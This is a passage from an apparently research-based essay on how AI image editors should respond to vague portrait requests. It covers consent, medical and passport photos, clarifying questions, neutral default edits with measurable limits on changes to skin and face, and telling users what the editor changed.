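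Meta drew criticism over consent in July 2026, when it launched an image model called Muse Image. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* explains that users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into an AI picture. Meta did not notify the person, who could prevent this only by opting out. Volichenko's point about defaults applies here too, since few people were likely to opt out, especially if they had never heard of the feature.

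The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to turn sharing off, and the talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness. Meta answered that its tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures. Those protections would not have helped someone who objected to a slimmer, paler version of herself. The OECD's *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash*, an AI-written entry in a register of incidents, records that Meta withdrew the feature within days and acknowledged that it had not met people's expectations of privacy.

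CAA's rule makes sense for putting a stranger into a new scene, but it is excessive for ordinary editing. People don't collect signed forms before brightening a photo of a birthday party, and they can't get them from dead grandparents whose pictures they want to restore. The level of the edit is a better guide to how much permission is needed. Edits to the photograph need no more permission than taking it did. Changes to another person's lasting features need more, because the user has no special authority over those features and that person may not see the result in time to object.

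An image editor has reason not to make unrequested changes to the looks of anyone but the user, and since it rarely knows who the user is, it has reason not to make them at all. When Mischa Anouk Smith's boyfriend asked for a dalmatian, the editor also gave her a new smile, and he didn't notice. If a user asks the editor to make their sister look slimmer in a group photo, it has to guess whether the sister wanted the change or the user is mocking her. The wording sometimes makes this clear. When it doesn't, the editor could reasonably either make the change in a family snapshot or decline, and the arguments so far don't show which is better.

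### Passports and medical photos

When a picture exists so that a third party can check something, neither the user nor the provider sets the standard. The US State Department tells passport applicants not to alter their photos with software, filters or AI. A border officer needs the photo to match the traveler's face, whether or not the traveler likes how it looks. Germany no longer relies on applicants to comply, and since 2025 its passport offices have accepted only digital photos that come directly from a certified photographer or from a machine in the office.

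If the user mentions a passport, an image model has enough information to leave her face unchanged and suggest retaking the photo in better light. Otherwise, it has to infer what the photo is for. A photo of someone facing the camera against a white wall could be meant for a visa or for LinkedIn, and a professional headshot can later end up on a security badge.

An unwanted edit to a medical photo could delay a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues found that two leading commercial editors treated moles as defects, and a mole may be what a patient wants her dermatologist to see. Even edits to the photograph itself, which are harmless elsewhere, carry some risk. Removing a yellow cast could hide jaundice, and reducing redness could make an infected wound look as if it were healing. The purpose of a close-up of a rash is obvious, but a selfie that a patient takes to show her doctor the colour of her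 face looks like any other selfie. An editor can't avoid every such mistake, but it will make fewer if it changes skin only when asked.

### Signs of distress

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that Instagram had contributed to her body dysmorphia. Her lawyers unrolled a nearly 35-foot banner covered with photos she had posted there. She testified that "almost all" of them had a filter (Fortune, 2026).

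Heavy filter use is a poor sign of distress because so many untroubled people share it. In court, the banner looks like a warning that Meta should have noticed, but nearly all the young women in Rosalind Gill's research used filters too, so most of their accounts could produce a similar banner.

Better signs have the same weakness to some degree. Suppose that 2% of an editor's users have body dysmorphic disorder, and the provider builds a detector for repeated edits to the same feature. (These figures are invented.) The detector flags 80% of the users with the disorder and 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it will flag 160 who have the disorder and 980 who don't, so about six in seven warnings will go to people without it. Many of them will just have been trying to get a picture right, and a message suggesting that they may be ill would be insulting as well as useless.

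A user's own words are much more informative. If she writes "fix my disgusting nose", she has said how she feels about it, though her words don't show whether she is ill, joking or having a bad day. The editor can at least avoid agreeing with her and change only her nose, since improving her chin as well would give her something new to worry about.

It is harder to decide whether the model should make the edit at all. A refusal could seem to confirm that something is wrong with her, and on the argument from autonomy the choice is hers. But therapists who treat body dysmorphic disorder try to reduce repeated checking and requests for reassurance, because these tend to keep the worry going. By the tenth version of the same nose, the model may be helping her check and seek reassurance in this way. It could then sensibly say that more versions may not help and mention where she can find support.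 If she writes that she wants to hurt herself, the reply should focus on getting her help, not on the photo.

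## Should the model ask what the person wants first?

An image model can ask a user what she means by "better" instead of guessing. But a question takes up her time, and a tactless one could hurt her feelings, so asking isn't always the considerate choice.

### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule. The model should ask when the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the expected value of its best guess, is greater than the cost of asking. If the answer reveals exactly what the user wants, the rule is:

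Σ p(w) V(e_w, w) − max Σ p(w) V(e, w) > c

In this formula, w is something the user might want and p(w) is its probability. V(e, w) is the value of edit e to someone who wants w, and e_w is the edit that matches w. The max picks the single edit with the highest average value, and c is the value lost by asking.

Suppose half the people who send a dim selfie and type "make me look better" want only better light, 30% also want spots removed, and 20% want their face reshaped as well. A picture that does what the user wanted scores 1. One that does too little scores 0.4, since the user can ask for more, and one that does too much scores −1. All these numbers are invented.

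| Edit | Wants only light (0.5) | Wants spots removed too (0.3) | Wants reshaping too (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Light and spots | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Light, spots and reshaping | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |

Without asking, the model's best guess is to fix only the light, which scores 0.7. With a clear answer it could score 1 every time, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user takes less than 0.3 off the score. That is half the penalty for an edit that does too little. A question the user can answer with one tap seems likely to stay under that limit.

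The result depends heavily on how much people mind over-editing. If they didn't mind at all, an over-edit would also score 1, the full edit would be right for everyone, and asking would gain nothing. A developer who believes nobody minds a bit of extra retouching will therefore see no reason to ask. In this example, the full edit beats the light-only edit once an over-edit scores more than 0.625, which would require users to mind over-editing less than under-editing.

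If the editor would otherwise make its best guess, the light-only edit, then making over-editing even worse than −1 doesn't make asking more valuable, because that edit never does too much. If it would otherwise make the full edit, asking raises the average from −0.6 to 1, a gain of 1.6. So asking helps most when the default edit is bad, and much less when it is careful.

### What happens when image models ask

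The best-known experiment on this comes from Google DeepMind. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built three agents that ask questions before drawing a picture. One of them listed everything the picture might contain, with a probability and an importance score for each item, and chose its question by multiplying importance by entropy:

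entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when all the possible answers are equally likely. Multiplying it by importance stops the agent from asking about things that hardly matter, such as the type of wood in a breakfast table. Ventura and colleagues measure the range of edits that a request allows, which is similar to entropy without the importance weighting. A wide range isn't enough to justify a question. "Add an animal" allows thousands of edits, but most users would be happy with many of them.

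The agent used one importance score for everybody. That is a reasonable shortcut for breakfast tables but would work badly for faces, because some women would be upset to lose a mole and others wouldn't miss it.

To test the agents, the researchers gave a language model a detailed description of a target picture and had it play the user. Each agent started with a short, vague prompt and asked questions for 15 turns. The best agent did without the list. It was a language model that followed four principles: don't ask for information you already have, reduce your uncertainty, stay relevant and make the question easy to answer. This is how it compared with drawing the picture immediately:

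| Set of target pictures | Match to the description, without → with questions | Similarity to the target picture, without → with questions |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.30 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| ImageInWords | 0.37 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| DesignBench | 0.35 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.69 |

The gains in the first column are very large, but the simulated user answered from the same description used for scoring. The gains in the second column, which compares the pictures themselves, are much smaller. Some scores stopped improving after about ten questions.

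Judging by human raters' rankings, asking questions first helped only a little, and less than the paper suggests. Hahn and colleagues report that raters preferred the agents' pictures in more than 80% of cases. But raters ranked four pictures at a time, three of them from agents, so an agent's picture would have come first 75% of the time by chance. When they ranked the pictures on content, the one drawn without questions came first 12.7% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the set, compared with 25% by chance.

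The researchers also surveyed 143 people who use image generators at least once a month. They report that 91% thought clarifying questions could help, including the 59.5% of all respondents who thought they were likely or very likely to help. The survey only described the feature, so respondents judged it without having to answer fifteen questions in a row.

A simulated user doesn't get bored by the twelfth question or wonder why the model is asking about facial details. It also knows exactly what the finished picture looks like, whereas a person with a dim selfie may know only that she dislikes it. The study is good evidence that answers contain useful information, but it provides little evidence about the burden of asking, which the rule also takes into account.

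Newer work is divided on whether a model should ask first. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate desktop software, includes a task in the image editor GIMP that opens with the request "make an annotated camera explainer". The agent is supposed to ask before it edits anything, and only then learns that the user wants labels on the lens, grip and mode dial. The task treats asking as a skill that an agent can fail at, but it involves a photo of a product, not of a person who may have feelings about the edit.

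The planner in *From Plans to Pixels* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and Lee, 2026) works out the details alone, turning a broad request into a list of small edits that other tools carry out. For a request to adapt a student loan advertisement to a rural audience, the plan added a farmer with a basket of produce and a village house or temple. An advertiser can decide whether those additions suit the campaign. If a planner did the same with "make me look better", its list of edits would amount to a list of faults in the person's face.

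If a model edits an image without first asking a question or making a plan, the result can be odd. When asked to "make the sky louder", the editor in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* removed a cloud.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives almost the same rule as decision theory (OpenAI, 2025). The model should try to fill gaps from context before asking, and weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. If a user wants help writing a Valentine's card to their husband, it should find out more, because a generic card wouldn't be much use.

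As with the card, a good response to "make me look better" depends on the person. But the document also said that models should usually "take a stab" at a request unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, and that they should start work while asking where possible. It separately required confirmation for actions beyond what the request clearly implies. A complaint about a dim photo arguably implies a request for better light, but it doesn't imply one for a narrower nose.

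OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's comparison of the old and new texts, reports that the model should now cover all the possibilities of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with the user when she might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The passage most relevant to portraits says the model should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An image editor makes this mistake when it smooths a woman's skin because most people would like it.

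These documents set out what OpenAI wants its conversational models to do. They don't show how often ChatGPT asks before it edits a selfie, and an image-editing model that an app calls directly may have no way to ask.

### How to word the question

"Shall I slim your face?" is a bad question even if the answer would be useful, because it suggests that the face needs slimming, which the user may never have considered. Ozimek and colleagues argued that automatic edits can make people discover flaws they had never noticed, and a question could do the same even if no edit follows.

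A user's agreement to an edit the model suggests is also a weaker reason to make it than her own request. People tend to go along with suggestions, particularly from something that seems to know more about pictures than they do. The argument from autonomy supports editing a user's jaw if she brings it up herself. If the model brings it up and she agrees, the provider shouldn't treat her agreement as a request, because the idea came from the model.

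The question "Light and background, or a retouch as well?" avoids the problem because it describes two services and doesn't mention any feature. But some people take "retouch" to mean removing a spot, and others take it to mean reshaping the chin. The model could make this clear by offering "a light retouch, such as spots and stray hair".

The gentler question gives the model less information. In the example above, it separates the half who want only light from everyone else, but it doesn't separate those who want spots removed from those who want reshaping. If the user chooses the retouch, the model's best edit is to remove the spots, which is worth 0.76 on average to that half. The overall average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88, so the question is worth 0.18, down from 0.3. Giving up 0.12 to avoid mentioning the shape of anyone's face seems reasonable, because someone who wants a narrower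 nose can still say so.

It does leave less room for annoyance. If a fifth of users gave up at the question and got nothing, the average would fall to about 0.70, no better than if the model had fixed the light without asking.

Two other questions may work well. The model can ask "What is the photo for?", which doesn't mention the face. The answer "my passport" is enough to decide how to edit the photo, though "a dating app" isn't. The model can also ask "Is there anything you'd like me to leave exactly as it is?", which gives the user a chance to bring up things she forgot to mention, including a feature she values.

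The model can also ask after the first edit. It fixes the lighting, returns the picture and offers a light retouch. Half the users in the example already have what they wanted and can ignore the offer, so only the other half spend time on it. This fits OpenAI's advice to ask and begin work at the same time. Asking afterwards works only if nobody minds the first edit, which depends on what the model should change without further instructions.

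### Showing versions, or adding a slider

Many people find it easier to choose between pictures than to describe what they want. The model could return two or three versions side by side, for example one with better light, one with warmer colour and one with the spots removed. The user can then choose without needing to know a word like "exposure".

Showing the user three edited versions can suggest a fault as easily as asking her a question can. If one version gives her a slimmer jaw, it may make her feel worse about herself, as seeing themselves with slimmer jaws did to people in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment. The versions may also limit or skew her choice. If all three smooth her skin, she can't choose to keep it as it is, and if they range from slight to drastic, the middle one will look moderate however much it changes. The model should therefore always include the original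 among the choices and reshape her face only if she asks.

A strength slider gives finer control, and its zero position is the original photo. The usual problem is that one label covers several edits. A slider called "beauty" may brighten the picture, smooth the skin and narrow the nose together, so a user who wants more light also gets a narrower nose. Separate sliders for light, colour and spots would avoid that, but they would take longer to use, and Tiggemann and colleagues linked heavier editing to greater dissatisfaction. A slider for each feature would also be close to a checklist of things to worry about.

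### Learning one person's taste

If a model remembered what a user chose last time, it might not have to ask again. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, tested a version of this idea at Meitu, the Chinese maker of beauty apps. Their system doesn't change the editor. It scores several retouched versions of a portrait and picks the one a particular user should like best:

score = shared taste + group taste + individual taste

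For each of 1,000 portraits, 25 volunteers each ranked three professional retouches. The researchers trained the system on rankings from 17 volunteers and tested it on six others, using portraits it hadn't seen. Given two retouches, it correctly predicted which one the volunteer preferred 72.83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. HPS v2, a general reward model from the same family as one that favoured slim faces, was right only 37.14% of the time, so developers shouldn't assume that such a model's score reflects what people want from a retouch.

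Knowing the individual contributed very little to the success. Predictions based on shared taste alone were right 71.83% of the time, and adding group taste raised that by one percentage point. Adding fifty of the volunteer's own rankings raised it by another 0.11 points. Either these people mostly agreed or the system missed what was distinctive about each of them. Storing a user's taste takes only 512 bytes, but on this evidence it wouldn't spare the model many questions.

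The volunteers also judged portraits from a public collection, so their choices may not reflect what they want done to their own faces. All three options were retouched, so nobody could choose the original. The researchers had first trained the shared part on comparisons between professional retouches and untouched photos, presumably with the retouch labeled as better. A system built this way can learn which retouch someone prefers, but not that she would rather have no retouching.

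Learned taste could entrench a harmful ideal. Suppose the woman with the dim selfie picks the brightest of three versions because she wants to see her face properly. A system that doesn't separate exposure from skin colour could record that she likes lighter skin. If it then offers her three versions with lighter skin, whichever she picks will reinforce the mistake. A system that learns group taste could also assign a new user a preference for lighter skin because it recorded one for people it classes as similar to her.

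Even an accurate record of a user's preferences may do harm. An editor that had learned Lise's taste while she was lightening her skin in photos would have kept lightening it after she stopped. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's revised guidance, models should adapt to a user's history but not overgeneralise from it. For portraits, a sensible limit is to remember preferences about the photograph, such as warm colours or a plain background, and to forget requests about lasting features once the edit is done, since the user can repeat them.

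### How to test it

A fair test would need people who want a better picture of themselves. Each would upload a photo, type a request in their own words and be randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first group, the editor would ask whether the person wants different light or a retouch. In the second, it would offer three versions along with the original. In the third, it would change the light and return the picture without asking. All three groups should use the same editor, because otherwise the test would partly measure which editor makes better images.

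The researchers would measure four things:

- how satisfied people are with the picture straight away
- whether they regret it a week later, when they may have used it and heard what their friends think
- how many abandon the request before they get a picture
- how they rate their own appearance a few days before the edit, just after it and a week later

If the question irritates people and the most irritated ones abandon their requests, those who remain will look satisfied, so the researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each group, including those who left. About 435 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in abandonment from 5% to 10%. That number would also be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in self-rated appearance, which is smaller than the effect Niu found with a beauty filter.

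The groups should include men, older people and people with darker skin, whom earlier experiments mostly left out. Half of the first group could get the question about what to leave as it is, which would show whether the wording changes how people feel about their faces. At the end, the researchers could ask everyone what they hoped for when they typed the request, and use the answers to replace the invented figures of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

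## What should the model change if it is told nothing more?

An editor that fixes the light first and offers a retouch afterwards still has to make the first edit without knowing what the user wants. It therefore needs a default set of changes that imply no judgement of the person's features. For the request "make me look better", the default would improve the light, colour balance, sharpness and background, and leave skin colour, face and body shape, apparent age and permanent marks unchanged.

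The default needs tolerances because brightening a photo changes nearly all its pixels, so "as they were" can't mean identical pixels. The figures below are starting points, which a provider should adjust after measuring how much its tools' results vary between unedited photos of the same person.

| What should stay the same | Limit for one picture | Limit for a group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness, after allowing for exposure | 3 points of L* | 1 point |
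| Skin hue, after allowing for the colour of the light | 4° | 1° |
| Proportions of face and body | the range in the person's unedited photos, or 2% if there is only one | 0.5% |
| Apparent age | 4 years | 1 year |
| Moles, scars, birthmarks and freckles | none removed or added | fewer than 1 in 100 lost |

The limits for single pictures have to be fairly loose because the tools, including age estimators, are imprecise. But an editor could lighten every dark-skinned person by 2.5 points and stay within the limit each time, so the group averages need a stricter limit. Averaging cancels out most of the random error but not a consistent shift towards lighter skin.

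The limits apply to the finished face, whatever the purpose of the edit. Photos taken in dim rooms are grainy, and software that removes the grain can also remove pores and fine lines. Noise reduction is meant to fix the photograph, but if it makes a woman look six years younger, it is also age smoothing. If the model can't separate grain from pores, it should leave some of the grain.

### Back to the dim selfie

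By the invented readings, the 52-year-old woman's edited selfie fails in three ways. Her skin was at least 6 points lighter than exposure could account for, her jaw was 6% narrower relative to her cheekbones, and she looked eight years younger.

Suppose instead that the editor lightens her face from L* 45 to 50, and a similarly light patch of wall also rises by 5 points. She looks lighter on the screen, but so does the whole room, so the edit doesn't count as skin lightening. Removing the lamp's yellow cast changes the colour of her skin and the wall together. The editor can also soften the clutter behind her, but moving her to a different room would be more than she asked for.

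Correcting the distortion from the close-up lens needs more care, because the correction makes her nose smaller. Software can calculate how much smaller if it knows how far the phone was from her face. Any narrowing beyond that amount counts as a change to her nose. If the distance is unknown, the model should leave the distortion alone by default, since "lens correction" would otherwise be an excuse for facial slimming.

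### Spots, shadows and teeth

People will disagree most about pimples, shadows under the eyes and yellow teeth. Many would be glad to have all three fixed without asking.

By default, the model should leave both pimples and moles in place and offer to remove spots. Pimples have the strongest case for removal, because they are temporary and Yang and colleagues counted acne among the things a retoucher should remove. But a model that removes pimples may also remove a mole by mistake, which is worse than leaving a pimple. The user will see a remaining pimple and can ask for its removal, but she may not notice that a small mole is missing until someone else does.

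Shadows under the eyes and yellow teeth are partly due to lighting, since a ceiling lamp casts shadows into the eye sockets and a yellow bulb makes teeth look yellower. The editor can correct for the lighting and leave the rest alone. If it lightens the shadow under the woman's chin, it can lighten the ones under her eyes by a similar amount. Once the whites of her eyes and a white collar look white, any yellow left in her teeth is probably their own colour, and the editor should whiten them further only if asked.

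Google Photos lets users choose these edits. PetaPixel's *Google Photos Can Now Smooth Skin and Whiten Teeth* (April 2026) reported the launch of tools for healing blemishes, smoothing skin and editing the under-eyes, irises, teeth, eyebrows and lips. The user selects a face, picks a tool and sets its strength. Some of these tools go well beyond a neutral default, but choosing one is close to an explicit request.

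### Keeping an editor within the limits

The most dependable way to stop an image generator from redrawing a face is not to let it draw the face. A provider can do this with a mask:

result = M × T(original) + (1 − M) × edited

The mask M is 1 for pixels on the person and 0 for the background, with values in between at the edges so that no seam shows. T is an ordinary adjustment of brightness and colour. The background comes from the generator, and the person comes from the original photo with only T applied. If T changes pixels according to their brightness and colour alone, it can't move the edge of a nose or erase a scar. It can still make skin too light, so the provider has to check the colour. The person will also look pasted in if the new background has different lighting from the old one.

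A provider that does let the generator draw the face can measure each result and reject those outside the limits. This check could include the before-and-after labels that Nair and colleagues used to count over-edits. The reliability of those labels depends heavily on the model producing them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, GPT-4o 70% and the older model CLIP 35%. The provider would still need to measure skin colour, face shape and age separately.

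Rejecting bad pictures reduces the problem without removing it. As an invented example, suppose an editor exceeds a limit in 20% of its pictures of light-skinned people and 40% of its pictures of dark-skinned people, and the check catches 80% of these but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Among the pictures that pass, about 5% for light-skinned people and 13% for dark-skinned people would still be outside the limits. Dark-skinned users would also wait longer, because more of their pictures would need another attempt. After two or three failures, the provider should stop retrying and return the masked version.

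Developers could make bad pictures rarer by training the model on examples that pair "make me look better" with edits in which a retoucher changed only the light and colour. These examples could include overexposed portraits in which the correct edit makes the skin darker. If developers also use a reward model, it has to score skin colour and apparent age separately, because a face-recognition score is a poor substitute. RetouchFormer, a model built only for retouching, had an average similarity of 0.986 on one of the test sets that Yang and colleagues used, yet they report that such models often smooth away skin texture.

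### Describing the face in the prompt

The easiest method is to add an instruction listing what to keep. Qwen's rewriting rules do this in general terms by requiring the person's ethnicity, gender and age to stay the same. Seo and colleagues tested a more specific version as a remedy for the skin lightening and racial changes they found in their audit.

The researchers took 500 of their earlier edits and had Gemini 3 Flash describe seven aspects of each original portrait: skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features such as wrinkles or birthmarks. Gemini condensed each description into a sentence or two beginning "Maintain the person's". The descriptions covered visible features and avoided racial labels, because a label might trigger the stereotypes the researchers were trying to prevent. The researchers then put this text in front of the original requests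 and ran the edits again.

They give results by racial group only for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's apparent race most. The race score runs from 1 (same) to 5 (completely changed). A skin score above 3 means lighter skin. A negative number in the table means the score fell when the description was added.

| Source portrait | Change in race score | Change in skin score |
|---|---|---|
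| Black | −1.48 | −0.72 |
| Indian | −1.23 | −0.68 |
| Latino | −1.08 | −0.58 |
| Southeast Asian | −0.88 | −0.47 |
| Middle Eastern | −0.79 | −0.43 |
| East Asian | −0.56 | −0.29 |
| White | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The small change in the race score for White people is unsurprising, since the editor had hardly ever altered their apparent race.

The race figures can't be right if they cover all of FLUX.2-dev's pictures in the sample. Its average race score before the remedy was 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. But the reductions for the seven groups, which were almost equal in size, average 0.87. The figures may cover only some of the pictures, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Each group also had only about 24 pictures from this editor. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because human raters also saw less unwanted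 change when the prompt included a description.

The remedy lowered average scores for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. One likely reason is that some descriptions conflicted with the request. The description for a Black woman in her thirties included an instruction to keep her colourful headwrap, which is hard to combine with a military uniform. Better lighting doesn't conflict with a headwrap, so the drop might be smaller for "make me look better", but the experiment used only prompts about jobs and vulnerability.

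Descriptions can also leave things out. An editor narrowed the Indian man's nose when it made him a surgeon. The description generated for him mentions his complexion, face shape, eyes and greying hair, but not his nose.

If the woman's selfie is dim, a model that describes her skin from it may call it darker than it is, and the editor could then keep her face underexposed to match the description. The provider should correct the light first and write the description from the corrected photo.

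Seo and colleagues argue that users shouldn't have to write such descriptions themselves, because the burden would fall on the people whose faces the editors already change most. A provider can add the text automatically, but it should still measure the result because the generator may not follow the instruction.

### Defaults that companies have chosen

Phone makers and video platforms faced a simpler version of this decision before instruction-guided editors became common. In October 2020, Google announced that face retouching would be off by default on new Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 4a (Android Authority, *Google will turn selfie retouching off by default with new Pixel phones*, 2020). Google's *More controls and transparency for your selfies* explains that a filter people don't know about can "quietly set a beauty standard" that they compare themselves with. Under the company's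 guidelines, retouching should also stay off once a user has turned it off.

Google also changed the wording. Its *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) advises designers to avoid "enhancement", "beautification" and "touch up", because these words imply that something is wrong with the person's face. On Pixel phones, Google calls the feature "Face retouching", labels its levels with terms like "low" and "high", and uses an icon of a face with an editing pen instead of sparkles.

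The published evidence for the policy is thin. Google says it ran several studies in four countries, and it reports that 80% of parents worried about filters and two-thirds of teenagers had been bullied over their looks in selfies. Neither figure shows how having a filter on by default affects people. The better argument for the policy is that it lets people choose, because that argument doesn't depend on proof of harm.

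Google has since used two of the three terms it had told designers to avoid, introducing the 2026 tools in Google Photos as "touch-up tools" for "subtle enhancements". It kept the more important part of its policy, because these tools do nothing until the user selects one.

Douyin and WeChat, by contrast, shipped cameras with beauty filters already switched on, and in 2025 YouTube altered people's videos after they uploaded them.

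The musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip from one of his interviews looked odd on YouTube Shorts, and other creators then found similar changes in their own videos. Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) reports that YouTube had not notified them or let them turn the processing off. According to Tubefilter (2025), YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, described the processing as an experiment with "traditional machine learning technology" to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". A spokeswoman said that it did not use generative AI.

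YouTube may well have described the technology accurately, but creators were worried about how they looked. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out that a phone processes a picture before its owner sees it, whereas these creators had already approved their videos.

Everything on Ritchie's list would count as an edit to the photograph, but some people still thought they were looking at a beauty filter. This is the best practical reason to set limits on the finished face instead of relying on a list of approved operations. The reports don't include measurements of anyone's skin or features, so we can't tell whether YouTube's edits would have exceeded such limits.

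On 26 August 2025, Ritchie promised an opt-out, and YouTube now has one. According to YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*, the platform may still adjust brightness, colour and sharpness automatically. These adjustments are still on by default. Creators can untick a box to prevent them, but only on a computer and only for future uploads.

### Can any default be neutral?

A critic could object that correcting the light is not neutral either. Cameras have long reproduced dark skin badly, and an automatic correction may do the same. If the picture is too dark, even a good correction lightens the skin on the screen.

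Google has admitted to part of this. Koenigsberger (2021) wrote in *Image equity* that the company had "struggled in this area in the past" and that unfair imaging tools could over-brighten skin or drain its colour. For the Pixel 6, Google made a set of changes it calls Real Tone. It added many more portraits of people of colour to its training data, adjusted exposure and white balance with advice from photographers and filmmakers, and reduced the effect of stray light, which tends to wash out darker skin. Google reports that the Pixel 6 came first for people of colour in a survey comparing leading phones, but the raters were the collaborators who had helped develop it.

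As part of Real Tone, Google also updated the one-tap "auto enhance" feature in Google Photos, which improves light and colour, to work across skin tones. The feature is already close to a neutral default, and it doesn't need a model that redraws faces.

Balestri notes that traditional white balance treats neutral grey as the correct average colour for a picture. When a brown face fills most of the frame, as in many selfies, the average should be brown, and software that pushes it towards grey drains colour from the skin. Taking the white point from the background avoids this, provided that the brightest part of the background is white.

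A good correction sometimes makes skin darker, because brightening an overexposed photo would make it worse. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), researchers ran skin-type software on 150 photos of one African American person. Many of the photos were overexposed, and the software mostly rated the skin as one of the lighter types, I to III. After they corrected the colours against the grey background, most ratings fell between III and V.

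Every default involves a choice about how skin should look in a photo, as the objection says, but the neutral default aims only for the colour a person's skin would have in good light. Someone can check that colour against the person, whereas nobody can check whether a nose is the right width. If the user has other photos of herself in daylight and lets the editor use them, they are a better guide to that colour than a wall.

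### Will people find it useless?

A provider might worry that users who ask to look better and get only better lighting will switch to an app that gives them smoother skin. There is little direct evidence on whether they would. Google's announcements about the Pixel don't report how many people turned retouching back on, which would be one of the most useful figures.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people don't simply want the prettiest result. In the comparison by Taesiri and colleagues, people preferred human edits to AI edits about two-thirds of the time, although software rated the AI edits more attractive. The reaction to YouTube's experiment shows that some people dislike even mild processing when they haven't asked for it, though creators who liked the change had no reason to complain.

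People clearly preferred BeautyGRPO's retouched portraits to other retouched versions, but they weren't given the option of an untouched portrait and weren't judging their own faces.

The objection is most convincing when the photo is already good. The woman with the dim selfie would see an obvious improvement, but someone who uploads a well-lit studio portrait might get back nearly the same picture and think the editor is broken. For a photo like that, the model should say that the lighting already looks good and ask what else the user would like. In both cases, a light retouch should be one tap away, so that users have less reason to leave.

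### Testing the default

To test the default, researchers should recruit people to upload their own photos. Each person would take one selfie in a dim room, one in ordinary light and one that is too bright, plus a reference photo in daylight with a colour chart. The researchers would then give each selfie to the editor several times with the request "make me look better", because the editor's results vary. Half the runs would use the neutral default and half the provider's existing behaviour.

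Researchers would measure how far each attribute had drifted and compare that with the limits, separately for each skin tone, age group and gender. They would use the reference photo to check whether the correction had brought the skin closer to its real colour or further from it.

About 420 people would be enough, with 140 in each of three bands of skin tone. If results for skin lightness have a standard deviation of 3 points, 140 people give an average accurate to within about half a point. An average drift of less than half a point would then confirm that an editor is within the limit of one. Researchers should also report how many single pictures exceed their limit, because an editor that lightened half the people by 5 points and darkened the other half by 5 would have an average drift of zero.

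Human raters would be a poor substitute for these measurements. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) found that a person's perceived race shifted ratings of their skin tone by the equivalent of 13 to 18 points of L*. Raters of all races had a similar bias, and it remained strong with about 250 diverse raters per image. If an editor changed someone's features enough to make them seem to be of another race, raters might report a change of skin colour that wasn't in the pixels. Raters in the study were fairly good at allowing for over- and underexposure, so they could still help judge whether the lighting looks right.

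Measurements can't show whether people like the result, so the people in the photos would also choose between three unlabelled pictures of themselves: the original, the neutral edit and the existing edit. Their choice can't replace the measurements, since people often accept a slightly improved face as their own.

If people chose the neutral edit no more often than the original, the default would be harmless but not worth having. If most chose the existing edit, the provider would have good reason to offer retouching more prominently. It should first check the choices within each group, because a majority made up mostly of people whose skin the editor leaves alone is little evidence of what the others want.

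## Should the model say what it changed?

Even an editor with a careful default will sometimes narrow a nose by accident, and the woman with the dim selfie may not notice. The editor could show her what it changed so that she can accept or undo it. The picture could also be labeled as altered by software for people who see it later. The case for telling the user is strong, provided that what she is told is true. Labels for viewers have a poor record of protecting body image, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

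### What to tell the user

A good account of an edit is short and specific, such as "I brightened the photo and softened the lines around your eyes." The user can check both statements against the original photo. "I gave you a fresh, natural look" is useless because nobody could check it. The account should list changes to the person's appearance first and leave out differences too small to measure reliably, since including them would make it too long to read.

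If the model doesn't list its changes, the user has to find them herself, and people are bad at this. *Altered Images* describes an experiment with photos that had been airbrushed to, for example, whiten teeth or remove wrinkles. More than half of the participants didn't notice the manipulation, and many who did couldn't say what was different. People who believed that manipulation was widespread did no better.

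Those participants judged one picture at a time, whereas the woman also has her original. A before-and-after view would show her both, but the new lighting could hide a change to her skin. It would be better to compare the edited picture with a copy of the original that has only the new lighting. If she can switch between them in the same spot on the screen, a change to her jaw will be much easier to see.

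She should also be able to undo each change separately. This is simple in an app with separate sliders for teeth and skin, but an instruction-guided editor draws all its changes at once, so there is no separate jaw edit to remove. Asking the editor to restore the original jaw generates another picture, which may change something else.

The app can restore a small area by copying its pixels from the original and adjusting them for the new light. This works for a missing mole or whitened teeth, but works badly for a narrower jaw because the neck and background next to it have moved too. So the provider should offer a button that restores the whole face, even if it can't offer an undo for each change.

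### Why the model's own account can be wrong

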